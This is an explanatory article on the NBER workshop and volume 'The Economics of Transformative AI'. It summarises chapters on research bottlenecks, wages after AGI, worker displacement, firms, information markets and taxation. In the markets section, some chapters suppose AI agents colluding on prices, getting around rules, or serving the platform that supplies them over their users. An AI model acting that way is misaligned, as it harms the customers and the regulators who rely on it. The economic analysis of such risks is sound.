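# The NBER Workshop on the Economics of Transformative AI as a Way into the Subject for Economists

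## How the workshop was set up and who was invited

The Economics of Transformative AI Workshop was a two-day meeting at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025. Invited economists presented papers that all started from the assumption that AI systems as capable as the best human minds already exist. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia organized the workshop for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They then edited the sixteen papers, with comments by other economists, into *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which the University of Chicago Press published on 4 September 2026.

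Brynjolfsson opened the workshop by saying that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI", in remarks that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reprint in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Besides producing sixteen papers, the workshop was meant to get economists with established specialties to apply them to a subject that, in the organizers' view, the profession was neglecting.

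### The NBER and what it does for an economist

On its page for the volume, the NBER describes itself as a private, non-profit and non-partisan organization founded in 1920. It appoints researchers as affiliates, most of them professors at North American universities. Much of its influence among economists comes from its working papers, a numbered series in which affiliates release research before any journal has reviewed it. An economics article can take years to get from submission to print, so economists read, cite and debate the working paper in the meantime. The organizers used the series for *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which sets out the questions they wanted colleagues to take up. The NBER issued it as Working Paper 34256 in the month of the workshop, and it was announced on five of the mailing lists that economists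 use to follow new work in their fields.

Unlike the large annual meetings where hundreds of economists present in parallel, an NBER conference has a short program, and everyone hears every paper. Each paper has a discussant, an economist who reads it closely and criticizes it in public. Presenting there gets an author expert comments and shows colleagues that the organizers take the work seriously. If a volume follows, the discussants publish too. For instance, the comment by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) on one of the labor papers has its own NBER page and citation. But hiring and promotion committees in economics generally give a conference chapter less credit than an article in a leading journal, so a young economist has reason to hesitate before spending a year on one. The NBER also bars its authors from making policy recommendations, so the volume's last part offers frameworks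 for thinking about taxes and safety spending without recommending specific policies.

### What "transformative AI" means

Before economists took an interest in the term, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2016 to call AI transformative if it brought about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the 2025 agenda defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs together, and its growth is the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to more labor or more capital. In the United States it has grown by very roughly 1 percent a year in recent generations. At that rate productivity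 doubles in about seventy years, compared with about twenty-three years at 3 percent and fourteen at 5 percent.

This definition is based on effect, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term, refers to the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can. A system with large gaps in its abilities would still count as transformative if it sped up productivity enough, while a brilliant system that firms found little use for would not. The numerical threshold appeals to economists because statistical offices already estimate productivity growth, though Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz ask in the volume how well those estimates would capture AI's contribution. Wladawsky-Berger also relays the agenda's list of possible sources of such growth: new goods and production processes, a sudden abundance of cognitive labor relative to everything else, or new kinds of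 organization.

### From Toronto in 2017 to Stanford in 2025

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017. Tyler Cowen (2017), an economist and blogger, was the discussant for a paper by Korinek, later an organizer of the 2025 workshop, and Joseph Stiglitz. Agrawal and his Toronto colleagues Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, published in 2019. Agrawal and colleagues now describe that book as mainly about narrow AI, systems that did one task well. In one chapter, though, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked what would follow if machines took over the production of ideas as well as goods, and discussed a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite within a finite time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the 2017 audience that the brain is a computer made of meat and "there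 is no magic there". Agrawal read from that talk at the start of the 2025 workshop.

The change between the two volumes was in how many economists had to start from the far end of the range. This work began outside the NBER. In March 2024 a workshop on the economics of transformative AI met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with money from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft from later that year, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal thank the workshop's participants for their suggestions. By December 2024, Korinek's summary of his own research for the NBER's magazine, also titled *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024), had pointed readers to the draft.

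The finished agenda of September 2025 has nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth; invention and innovation; income distribution; the concentration of decision-making and power; geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for political ends); information and knowledge; AI safety and alignment; meaning and well-being; and the transition itself. Under these headings it lists 21 questions, which the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces in full in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. Some are ordinary economic questions applied to AI, such as what the main bottlenecks to growth will be, meaning the steps that AI does not speed up and that hold back everything else. Others are well outside the usual range of economics. One is how to weigh the benefits of AI against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Another is how people keep a sense of worth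 once, in Keynes's phrase, the economic problem is solved.

In 2026, the agenda also appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The volume shares its title with a different book, a collection of 21 essays that Project Liberty Institute announced in December 2025 and that forms the second volume of Stanford's *Digitalist Papers*.

### The premise

Each author received an invitation and an assignment, wrote a paper in a field they already knew, and presented it at Stanford. According to the NBER workshop page, each paper had 20 minutes for the authors, 10 for the discussant and 20 for questions. That comes to more than thirteen hours for the sixteen papers over two days. The papers appeared a year later with the discussants' comments.

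Brynjolfsson gave the participants an unusual assignment, which was to "suspend disbelief" and think about AI that might arrive in the next few years. Brynjolfsson described this AI with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 had written of a "country of geniuses in a data center". The editors take this to mean millions of systems, each at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive domain and working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Authors were to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and reason from there about their own area.

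An economist who accepts this premise for the length of a paper no longer has to forecast AI, which few economists are trained to do. The paper instead defends a claim of the form "if such systems exist, then wages (or tax revenue, or the number of firms) will behave like this", and economists have well-tried ways of checking such claims. They can ask whether the conclusion follows from the model, which assumption the result depends on, and what happens when that assumption is relaxed. A labor economist who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that such systems will exist can write the same chapter as a colleague who is sure they will. Korinek had already worked this way with Donghyun Suh, comparing an economy in which automation continues at its old pace with two in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years. In the transformative cases, output grew more than tenfold and wages collapsed.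 Korinek presents these as scenarios against which to test institutions and does not predict which will come true.

Anyone who wants to act on a conditional result still needs to judge how likely the condition is, and the workshop's method leaves that judgment to others. The editors say only that the probability is not zero and the stakes are high. The premise is also incomplete. It specifies what the systems can do in *cognitive* work but leaves out robots, the cost of an hour of machine genius, and who owns the data center. Authors had to fill these gaps, so two papers that start from the same premise may be about different worlds.

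The premise also had the advantage of leaving the effect on growth open. Brynjolfsson called the technology transformative AI, but participants had to assume an ability, which is closer to AGI. The agenda's definition of transformative AI includes a three- to fivefold rise in productivity growth, so assuming it in that sense would have meant assuming the answer. Under the workshop's premise, an author could accept the geniuses and still conclude that growth would barely rise, though some participants were reluctant to accept even the geniuses.

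### Who took part

Fifty-one people appear in the volume's table of contents, thirty-three of them as authors and eighteen only as discussants. Agrawal and Goldfarb did both.

| Authors | Subject | Discussants |
|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb | The value of "genius on demand" | Luis Garicano |
| Benjamin Jones | AI in research and development | Bronwyn Hall |
| Diane Coyle, John Lourenze Poquiz | Measuring AI in economic statistics | Carol Corrado |
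| Susan Athey, Fiona Scott Morton | Competition and welfare | Catherine Tucker |
| Gillian Hadfield, Andrew Koh | An economy of AI agents | Kevin Bryan |
| Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin, John Horton | AI agents and market design | David Rothschild |
| Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock, Eduard Talamàs | Firms | Toby Stuart |
| Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre | Workers' capacity to adapt to job loss | Dimitris Papanikolaou |
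| Pascual Restrepo | Work and growth under AGI | Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari, Omeed Maghzian |
| Betsey Stevenson | What there is to fear after AGI | Ioana Marinescu |
| Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan, Sophia Pink, Ashesh Rambachan | Algorithms that help people choose | Abhishek Nagaraj |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, Zoë Hitzig | Central and dispersed decision-making | Avi Goldfarb |
| Sendhil Mullainathan, Ashesh Rambachan | Algorithms in science | Ajay Agrawal, John McHale, Alexander Oettl |
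| Joseph Stiglitz, Màxim Ventura-Bolet | The information ecosystem | Wei Li |
| Anton Korinek, Lee Lockwood | Public finance | Matthew Weinzierl |
| Charles Jones | Spending to reduce existential risk | Judith Chevalier |

The chapters cover a wide range of fields, from growth theory and national accounts to antitrust, behavioral economics and optimal taxation, but there are gaps. No chapter is mainly about monetary economics, asset pricing, development, trade, or environment and energy, though the NBER has standing programs in all of them. Geoeconomics, one of the nine Grand Challenges, also has no chapter of its own, though Athey and Scott Morton model countries that import their AI. Scheduling probably didn't help. NBER's *Conferences and Meetings, Fall-Winter 2025* (2025) lists a meeting on financial frictions and systemic risk on the same two days as the workshop, and the annual tax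 policy conference on the first of them.

The list ranges in seniority from Stiglitz, who shared the Nobel prize in 2001, to doctoral students such as Shahidi and Benjamin Manning at MIT. It leans towards people who had already worked on the subject. More than a dozen of the fifty-one, including Athey, Restrepo and Stevenson, had written for the 2019 volume. For others, such as the public-finance economists Lockwood and Weinzierl, AI was some distance from their usual work, so adopting the workshop's premise was the biggest change for them.

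The organizers came to AI from different areas of research. Agrawal is a professor of strategic management who has written two books on AI as a prediction technology. Brynjolfsson has long studied how computers affect productivity. Korinek first studied financial crises and, according to the Richmond Fed, turned exclusively to AI over the past decade. In August 2025, a month before the workshop, he launched an institute for the economics of transformative AI at his university.

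The money came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a philanthropic funder of research, and from Microsoft, through an NBER initiative on digital economics and AI that Tucker and Goldfarb lead. Microsoft sells AI, and there were other links to the industry. Korinek sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, whose chief executive supplied the wording of the premise. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist at the time. According to disclosures published by the NBER, Agrawal is a paid director of a program for start-ups and serves on two company boards, and industry pays for part of Brynjolfsson's lab. A skeptic could fairly say that the premise is the AI companies' forecast with the date removed. The results are harder to read as advertising, since they include workers' share of national income falling towards zero and an argument for spending heavily to reduce the risk of extinction.

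### Invitation and open call

The NBER's notice for the workshop dinner (*Economics of Transformative AI Workshop*, 2025) repeats its rule that conferences are by invitation, but for many of them anyone can compete for an invitation by submitting a paper. Brynjolfsson co-organized such a meeting at Stanford in May 2026. The call for papers, NBER's *AI and Economic Measurement*, welcomed authors with and without NBER affiliations, early-career scholars and early-stage work. Authors could also submit the same paper to the *Journal of Financial Economics*, a possible route to the kind of publication that promotion committees value most. The call for the tenth annual AI conference in Toronto in September 2026, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, was open on similar terms and promised a place to every co-author of an accepted paper. The NBER had run a *Young Scholars Workshop on the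 Economics of Artificial Intelligence* as early as 2020.

The open calls were mostly for the study of AI as it is. The measurement conference was about data and statistics, the Toronto one was about AI in China, and neither call was for papers that suppose a country of geniuses. To contribute such a paper in 2025, a newcomer needed an invitation or a co-author who had one. Most of the junior researchers in the table wrote with a senior one: Koh with Hadfield, Pink with Ludwig and Mullainathan, and Ventura-Bolet with Stiglitz. Sam Manning and Aguirre come closest to an exception, because they wrote their chapter without a senior professor. Manning came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute outside the economics departments.

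## The papers on research, growth and work

Three theoretical chapters in the volume start from the country of geniuses but describe quite different economies. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask who does which work, Benjamin Jones asks how much faster research becomes, and Restrepo asks what people earn once computers can do everything.

### Routine workers and geniuses

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) place all the questions an organization might face on a line from 0 to 1. The organization knows the answer to one question, in the middle of the line. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, but uncertainty grows with the distance, d, from the known question. A manager decides who handles each question.

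A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, much as a paralegal applies precedent. A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, with an effort that rises with the square of the distance. The value of their answers is:

- routine worker: 1 − d/q, up to a distance q, beyond which it is better to give no answer
- human genius: 1 − h × d²
- AI genius: 1 − a × d²

Here h and a measure how quickly the effort increases for a human genius and for AI. The paper assumes that AI can do everything the genius can and is available in unlimited numbers, but is no more efficient (a is at least as large as h).

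Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, so the manager assigns them to the questions where they improve most on a routine worker. With q = 0.4 and h = 2, a genius adds 0.42 at a distance of 0.2, 0.68 at 0.4, and 0.5 at the ends of the line. The gain is largest at 0.4, where routine workers give up, so the geniuses work around that point and the most distant questions go unanswered.

In the short run after AI arrives, organizations keep their routine workers where they are. AI takes over the nearer part of the geniuses' work, along with questions that nobody answered before, and human geniuses move to the most remote questions, where their advantage over AI is largest. In the long run the manager reassigns everyone, and routine workers lose all their work if a is at most 1/q². In the example 1/q² is 6.25, so an AI with a = 6, three times as inefficient as the human genius, would still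 displace every routine worker. The AI only has to give useful answers as far out as routine workers do, which is a much looser condition than the one in the abstract, where displacement is tied to AI approaching the efficiency of human geniuses.

The result is this harsh partly because the model has no wages. The manager compares the value of answers and ignores what a paralegal or an hour of computing costs, so workers cannot keep their jobs by being cheaper. The geniuses' answers are also lost after they are used. If they lasted, each would give routine workers a new point to extrapolate from, and routine work might spread along the line instead of disappearing. The paper notes that treating AI as an independent worker, rather than as a tool that people use, may miss its most promising uses.

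### Bottlenecks in research

Suppose a research project has ten steps of a month each, and AI makes nine of them almost instant. The tenth, say watching how laboratory animals respond to a drug, takes as long as before, so the project now takes about one month instead of ten. Making the AI a thousand times better at the nine steps would change almost nothing, because there is hardly any time left to save on them. An AI that could also do half of the tenth step would double the project's speed.

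Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

With p = 0.9 and k = 100, the whole goes 9.2 times faster. Raising k to infinity increases the speedup only to 10, whereas raising p to 0.95 with k still at 100 increases it to almost 17.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model on the same idea. He leaves AI's abilities open: it can do any share of research tasks and be any number of times better at them than a person, up to infinity. Progress depends on a kind of average over all tasks:

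rate of progress ∝ [average of (output of each task)^θ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the result would be an ordinary average, and strong performance on one task would make up for weakness at another. The further θ falls below zero, the more the weakest tasks determine the result. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law.

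His speed-ups are nonetheless larger than Amdahl's, because his laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money around. Once AI does some tasks at practically no cost, the laboratory spends everything on the tasks that remain. With θ = −1 and an infinitely good AI, the speed-up is

(1 / share of the original budget that went to the remaining tasks)²

In the ten-step project, eliminating nine steps gives one factor of ten, and spending ten times as much on the remaining step gives another.

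| Share of time or budget on steps that become instant | Speed-up if the other steps take as long as before | Speed-up if the freed money goes to the other steps (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| One half | 2 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 100 |
| Fourteen fifteenths | 15 | 225 |

Jones assumes that about two thirds of research spending goes to people and the rest to machines, materials and buildings. If everything in that third became infinitely productive but people kept all their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would go 4 times faster, and if it took over 90 percent of them, 225 times faster. These are upper limits, and they assume that money can speed up whatever remains. A lab with ten times the budget can hire ten times as many technicians, but it can't finish a five-year survival study in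 six months. For steps like that, the middle column of the table is the better guide.

Jones counts AI as transformative only if it brings a tenfold acceleration. He says the editors also suggested this target, which is stricter than the three- to fivefold acceleration in their agenda. With θ = −1, reaching it depends more on how many of human researchers' current tasks AI takes over than on how intelligent AI is. No level of intelligence is enough until AI does about half of those tasks. If AI does 60 percent of them, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are today, and if it does 80 percent, only about 10 times.

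How far to trust these figures depends on θ. Jones and a co-author had estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value near −1, but they compared only the people on research teams, not machines. He also points out that his computer takes a minute over a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is decent evidence about tools that do one task very well, but weaker evidence about a system that takes on most tasks at once, since it might remove several bottlenecks together.

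Even where AI speeds up a field, Jones expects the gain to shrink further in the economy as a whole, which averages over fast and slow fields. He still thinks AI is important. If productivity growth rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, gives little weight to bottlenecks. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do every human task, including physical ones using robots. By this definition, AGI has not arrived if some human step still limits progress. Cunningham takes Jones to expect modest growth because AGI is decades away, but Jones gives no date, and in Jones's model progress becomes enormously faster as AI takes over nearly all tasks. The two are mostly describing different kinds of AI. The workshop's premise covers only cognitive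 work, so Jones's bottlenecks could still matter under it, because genius-level AI might still depend on human technicians.

Official statistics might also miss a modest acceleration. In their chapter, Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz assume only that AI supplies free digital services and better personalized ones, and they argue that gross domestic product misses much of both. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary in the volume's introduction, Coyle and Poquiz propose broader measures of welfare and data collected in real time.

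### Wages when computers can do any work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes more about AI than Jones does. He assumes that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any job, including physical work through machines and even a therapist's work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Every job can therefore be automated, though some may not be worth automating.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work, which he calls "bottleneck" and "supplementary" and the editors call essential and accessory. Work is essential if the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Accessory work, such as the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed while everything else grows.

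The number of people is limited, so if only people did some essential job, its price would keep rising until it paid to use machines. Sooner or later, therefore, compute does all essential work, with or without people alongside. From then on, if all work is essential,

output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers)

where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A worker's compute equivalent is the compute needed to replicate that worker at the most demanding task they can do. Accessory work adds a term of its own, but this is always smaller than the compute equivalent of the people who do it. Before AGI, compute and people can make each other more productive. In this equation they simply add up, and so

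wage = A × compute needed to replicate the worker

If the computing that could replace an accountant rents for $40 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. People still do some accessory jobs because their wages are lower than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

Wages therefore stop growing while output grows with compute. Workers' share of income can be no larger than the human share of all compute, human and machine, which tends to zero. (Korinek and Lockwood discuss what governments could tax instead of labor.) Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a while. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion people. He cites 10^21 for all the world's computers, from a 2023 source. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, compute would have to double 16 to 23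 times from that level just to match humanity. The long-run ceiling he cites is 10^54, at which the human share would be negligible.

When AI also does the science in Restrepo's model, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. He concludes that growth speeds up but does not explode, though this depends on his taking the growth of compute as given. If people spent a fixed share of output on building more computers, the same equations would give ever faster growth until something else ran short.

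In *Discussion*, their printed comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also want a model that explains where the compute comes from, but they worry there will be too little of it. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They add that many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people, so firms may keep hiring long after they could in principle automate. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown in chips, but algorithms also have theoretical limits.

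### Do workers lose?

A falling share of a growing total can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. If a small group of them set up a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, they would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy, moving them into the zone cannot raise total output, so they must earn at least as much outside it.

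The comparison, however, is with an economy that has no automation at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that moving from today's partial automation to full automation may well hurt workers. Restrepo's account of the transition supports this point. If the pace of automation depends on new algorithms rather than on scarce compute, people whose work machines cannot yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly when the last of their tasks becomes automatable. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that people would still receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI came to dominate politics.

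The proof of the no-AGI zone also needs compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Cunningham treats AGI as a perfect substitute for labor and expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually, but does not work out what this would do to wages. In the standard textbook formula, with "land" for all such resources, the two assumptions together allow wages to collapse:

output = (people + machines)^s × land^(1−s)

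wage = s × [land / (people + machines)]^(1−s)

Suppose s is two thirds, the usual figure for labor's share, and land is fixed. If machines multiply the total workforce by eight, wages halve. If they multiply it by a thousand, output rises a hundredfold and wages fall by 90%.

In both models a person earns what it costs to replace them with a machine, but the models differ in what happens to the value of the machine's work. Restrepo assumes constant returns to compute and labor alone, so doubling both doubles output even with no additional land. One more unit of compute then always adds at least A to output, and wages settle at a level above zero. If land is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and human wages fall along with the machines' earnings. The no-AGI zone doesn't protect its inhabitants because they need farmland and electricity too, and would have to outbid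 the data centers for them.

Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in this case and gives two replies. The first is that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. In the formula, though, wages fall unless that supply grows as fast as the machines do or general productivity makes up the difference. If the combined workforce doubled every year on fixed land, productivity would have to rise by about 26 percent a year just to keep wages level. His second reply is that the total of wages and rents would still rise. In the thousandfold case it rises by a factor of about 33, but nearly all of it is rent. Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but people who own none of them would not receive the rent.

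*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek, also finds that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale. Restrepo's result is most reliable while land and energy are still easy to obtain. But his chapter is about the very long run, and there the formula with fixed land is the better guide, because as compute grows, any resource that can't grow as fast will matter more.

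### Who could cope with losing a job

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre turn from the long run to today's American workers. They cover 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of the US workforce. They assume only that AI can do or change many of the tasks in the occupations they class as exposed, which is a much weaker assumption than the workshop's premise. For each occupation, they combine this exposure with an index of how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. The index is based on workers' savings and other liquid wealth, their age, the population density of their area, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations.

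More exposed workers also tend to have more capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median on the index. The authors worry about workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, most of whom do clerical and administrative work. The volume's introduction puts this group at 7.2 million people, while the January 2026 version of the paper puts it at 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workers covered.

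In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, Papanikolaou (2025) objects that exposure is a poor guide to who loses a job. If AI takes over a few of an occupation's tasks, its workers can spend more time on the others, and demand for those workers may even rise. But his research with colleagues on American earnings from 1980 to 2010 found that people already in an occupation lost a little even when new technology increased demand for it, while newcomers gained. Older and relatively well-paid workers lost the most. This is a problem for the index, because well-paid people tend to have savings, which raise their scores. Papanikolaou would also weight the index's four parts by how much each is known to help displaced workers, instead of averaging them or using a statistical procedure to set the weights.

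Under the workshop's premise, the index would probably overstate how well displaced workers would cope. Transferable skills help a displaced office worker only if there are other jobs to move to, and a machine that matched the best minds in every field would threaten many of those jobs too. Savings would still support the worker for a while.

Restrepo's title comes from his closing remark that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would notice after AGI. Betsey Stevenson (2025) considers how that would affect people, assuming that machines do most economically valuable work. According to the editors' introduction, she looks for lessons in the experience of women who found a purpose beyond housework once appliances did much of it, and she expects jobs to change first, then the economy, and finally people's idea of what their lives are for. The comparison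 is only partly encouraging, because many of those women found their new purpose in paid work.

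## The papers on markets, information, taxes and extinction risk

### Markets and firms

If most income goes to the owners of AI, as Restrepo expects, much depends on how many owners there are and what they can charge. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI can replace workers and raise productivity, but that some countries have to buy it from foreign monopolists. Agrawal and colleagues describe the result as "double harm" because workers in the importing country lose their jobs and the monopolists' prices reduce what people can afford. The country can be worse off even though its firms have become more productive.

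Hadfield and Koh (2025) assume that AI agents do business on their own behalf, much faster than people and in perfect coordination. Such agents might collude on prices more easily than human managers do, or get around rules written with human psychology in mind. Hadfield and Koh argue that contract law and market oversight would need to be redesigned. Bryan (2025) is a published discussion of their chapter.

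Shahidi and his co-authors start from Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. Finding a supplier, haggling and enforcing a contract cost money, so it is often cheaper to employ someone. If AI agents can do all this for almost nothing, as the chapter assumes, many firms lose their reason to exist. Customers may not gain much, though, if the agent puts the interests of the platform that supplies it first.

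Chatterji, Rock and Talamás assume that any start-up can rent genius-level AI, so large corporations would lose their advantage in attracting talent. Data, relationships and physical assets would then matter more, which might make some industries more concentrated and others more fragmented.

### Local knowledge and central decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They take up a 1945 essay in which Friedrich Hayek argued against economists who wanted a planning board to set prices and production targets. He objected that the board could never have the information it needed. Much of that information is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is about to leave half empty. The people who know such things often can't put them into words, or can't pass them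 on before they go out of date, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume AI that can do all human cognitive work and argue that it would remove much of this objection. Their key term is "alienable", a legal word for property that its owner can transfer to someone else. A café's ovens are alienable, but the manager's sense of what the neighborhood likes to eat is inalienable as long as it exists only in her head.

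This affects who should own the ovens. If a franchise company owns them, a manager who falls out with the company can't use her knowledge, so she has less reason to acquire it. If she owns them, she could carry on alone, so she can bargain for a larger share of the profits, which makes acquiring the knowledge worth the effort. The café therefore does better if she owns the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership.

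Now suppose that AI can work out the neighborhood's tastes from sales records. The company can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and it can also coordinate its cafés. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to be better in the model if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realize without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters also has limited attention. If a company has 100 cafés but can keep track of only 50, the λ it needs is twice as high as if it could follow all 100. AI lowers this hurdle too.

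Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose head office used software in the 1980s to tell stores when to bake and when to hand out free samples. But Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that much of a franchise's local routine is already in the manual, while the head office also has knowledge that is hard to transfer, about marketing and supply chains. AI could give café owners that knowledge and let them do without the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect centralization to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

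A manager whose living depends on what she knows also has good reason to keep it from head office, unless AI can infer it without her help. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which says that productive knowledge is "held privately by those who acquired it through their work". Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about cafés, that doesn't show that a planned economy would work. A café chain can look up the market price of an oven, but there would be no such price if a planner owned every oven, as Ludwig von Mises had argued before Hayek.

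### Who pays for information

In 1980 Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman showed that a market cannot stay perfectly efficient. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from finding out more, so nobody would pay for the research that makes prices accurate. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that he and Ventura-Bolet had extended this argument to AI.

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, news producers earn money from visits, through advertising and data collection. Suppose a newspaper spends $10,000 on an investigation that attracts 100,000 visits worth 12 cents each, for a profit of $2,000. If AI then gives 40 percent of those readers the findings directly, the newspaper earns only $7,200 and has no reason to pay for another investigation. As AI gets better at passing on the news, fewer people visit the newspaper,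 which eventually produces less news for AI to pass on.

AI can also make falsehoods cheaper to produce and change how well readers recognize them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that without accountability, content moderation and intellectual property protection, there may be less truthful information and a larger share of misinformation. The printed comment, Li (2025), *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, describes the model as a trade-off between AI's gains in gathering and transmitting information and the losses in producing it.

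All of this requires only AI that processes and transmits information well, which it already does, rather than a country of geniuses. With a country of geniuses, AI might carry out some of the investigations itself. That would make them cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for the computing, and would face the same problem if rivals could copy the results.

Mullainathan and Rambachan are more hopeful about AI as a source of knowledge. They assume that algorithms can turn scientists' hunches into testable hypotheses and keep revising a model as data come in. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Mullainathan and Rambachan expect this to change the methods of science as well as its speed.

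With Ludwig and Pink, they also write about everyday choices. They assume that AI can learn to distinguish what a person would want on reflection from what they want on impulse. It could then help people search, foresee the results of each option and stick to a decision. The authors call this "first-person" paternalism because it holds people to their own considered judgment rather than an official's.

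### Taxing wages, then spending, then AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood assume that machines will become able to do essentially all valuable work, including physical work. They divide the period after that into two stages.

In Stage 1, people still consume most of what the economy produces but earn less and less of it as wages. If s is labor's share of output, the most that a tax on wages can raise is

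revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

where ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5 and labor's share at today's two thirds, the limit is 50 percent of output. If labor's share fell to 10 percent, even a 95 percent tax on wages would raise only 9.5 percent of output, and American governments currently collect about 25 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live off capital. Unlike a tax on investment income, a consumption tax doesn't penalize saving. With a permanent sales tax of 25 percent, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If the $100 is invested at 5 percent, it becomes $105 and buys $84 worth next year, so saving still earns 5 percent. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes. On the same principle, a government in Stage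 1 should tax the AI services that households buy, but generally not the robots and computers that firms use in production.

Stage 2 begins when AI systems own most of the capital and use most of their output for their own purposes, such as building more computers. A tax on human consumption then misses most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree, who gets more this year by cutting more but leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people put on next year's well-being relative to this year's. With β at 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the AI's capital each year, after the AI's own spending.

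Under one assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, this rate depends on human patience and not on how productive AI is. The volume's editors highlight this result, but it holds only under that assumption. Under one that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate rises with AI's productivity and is about 11 percent when AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

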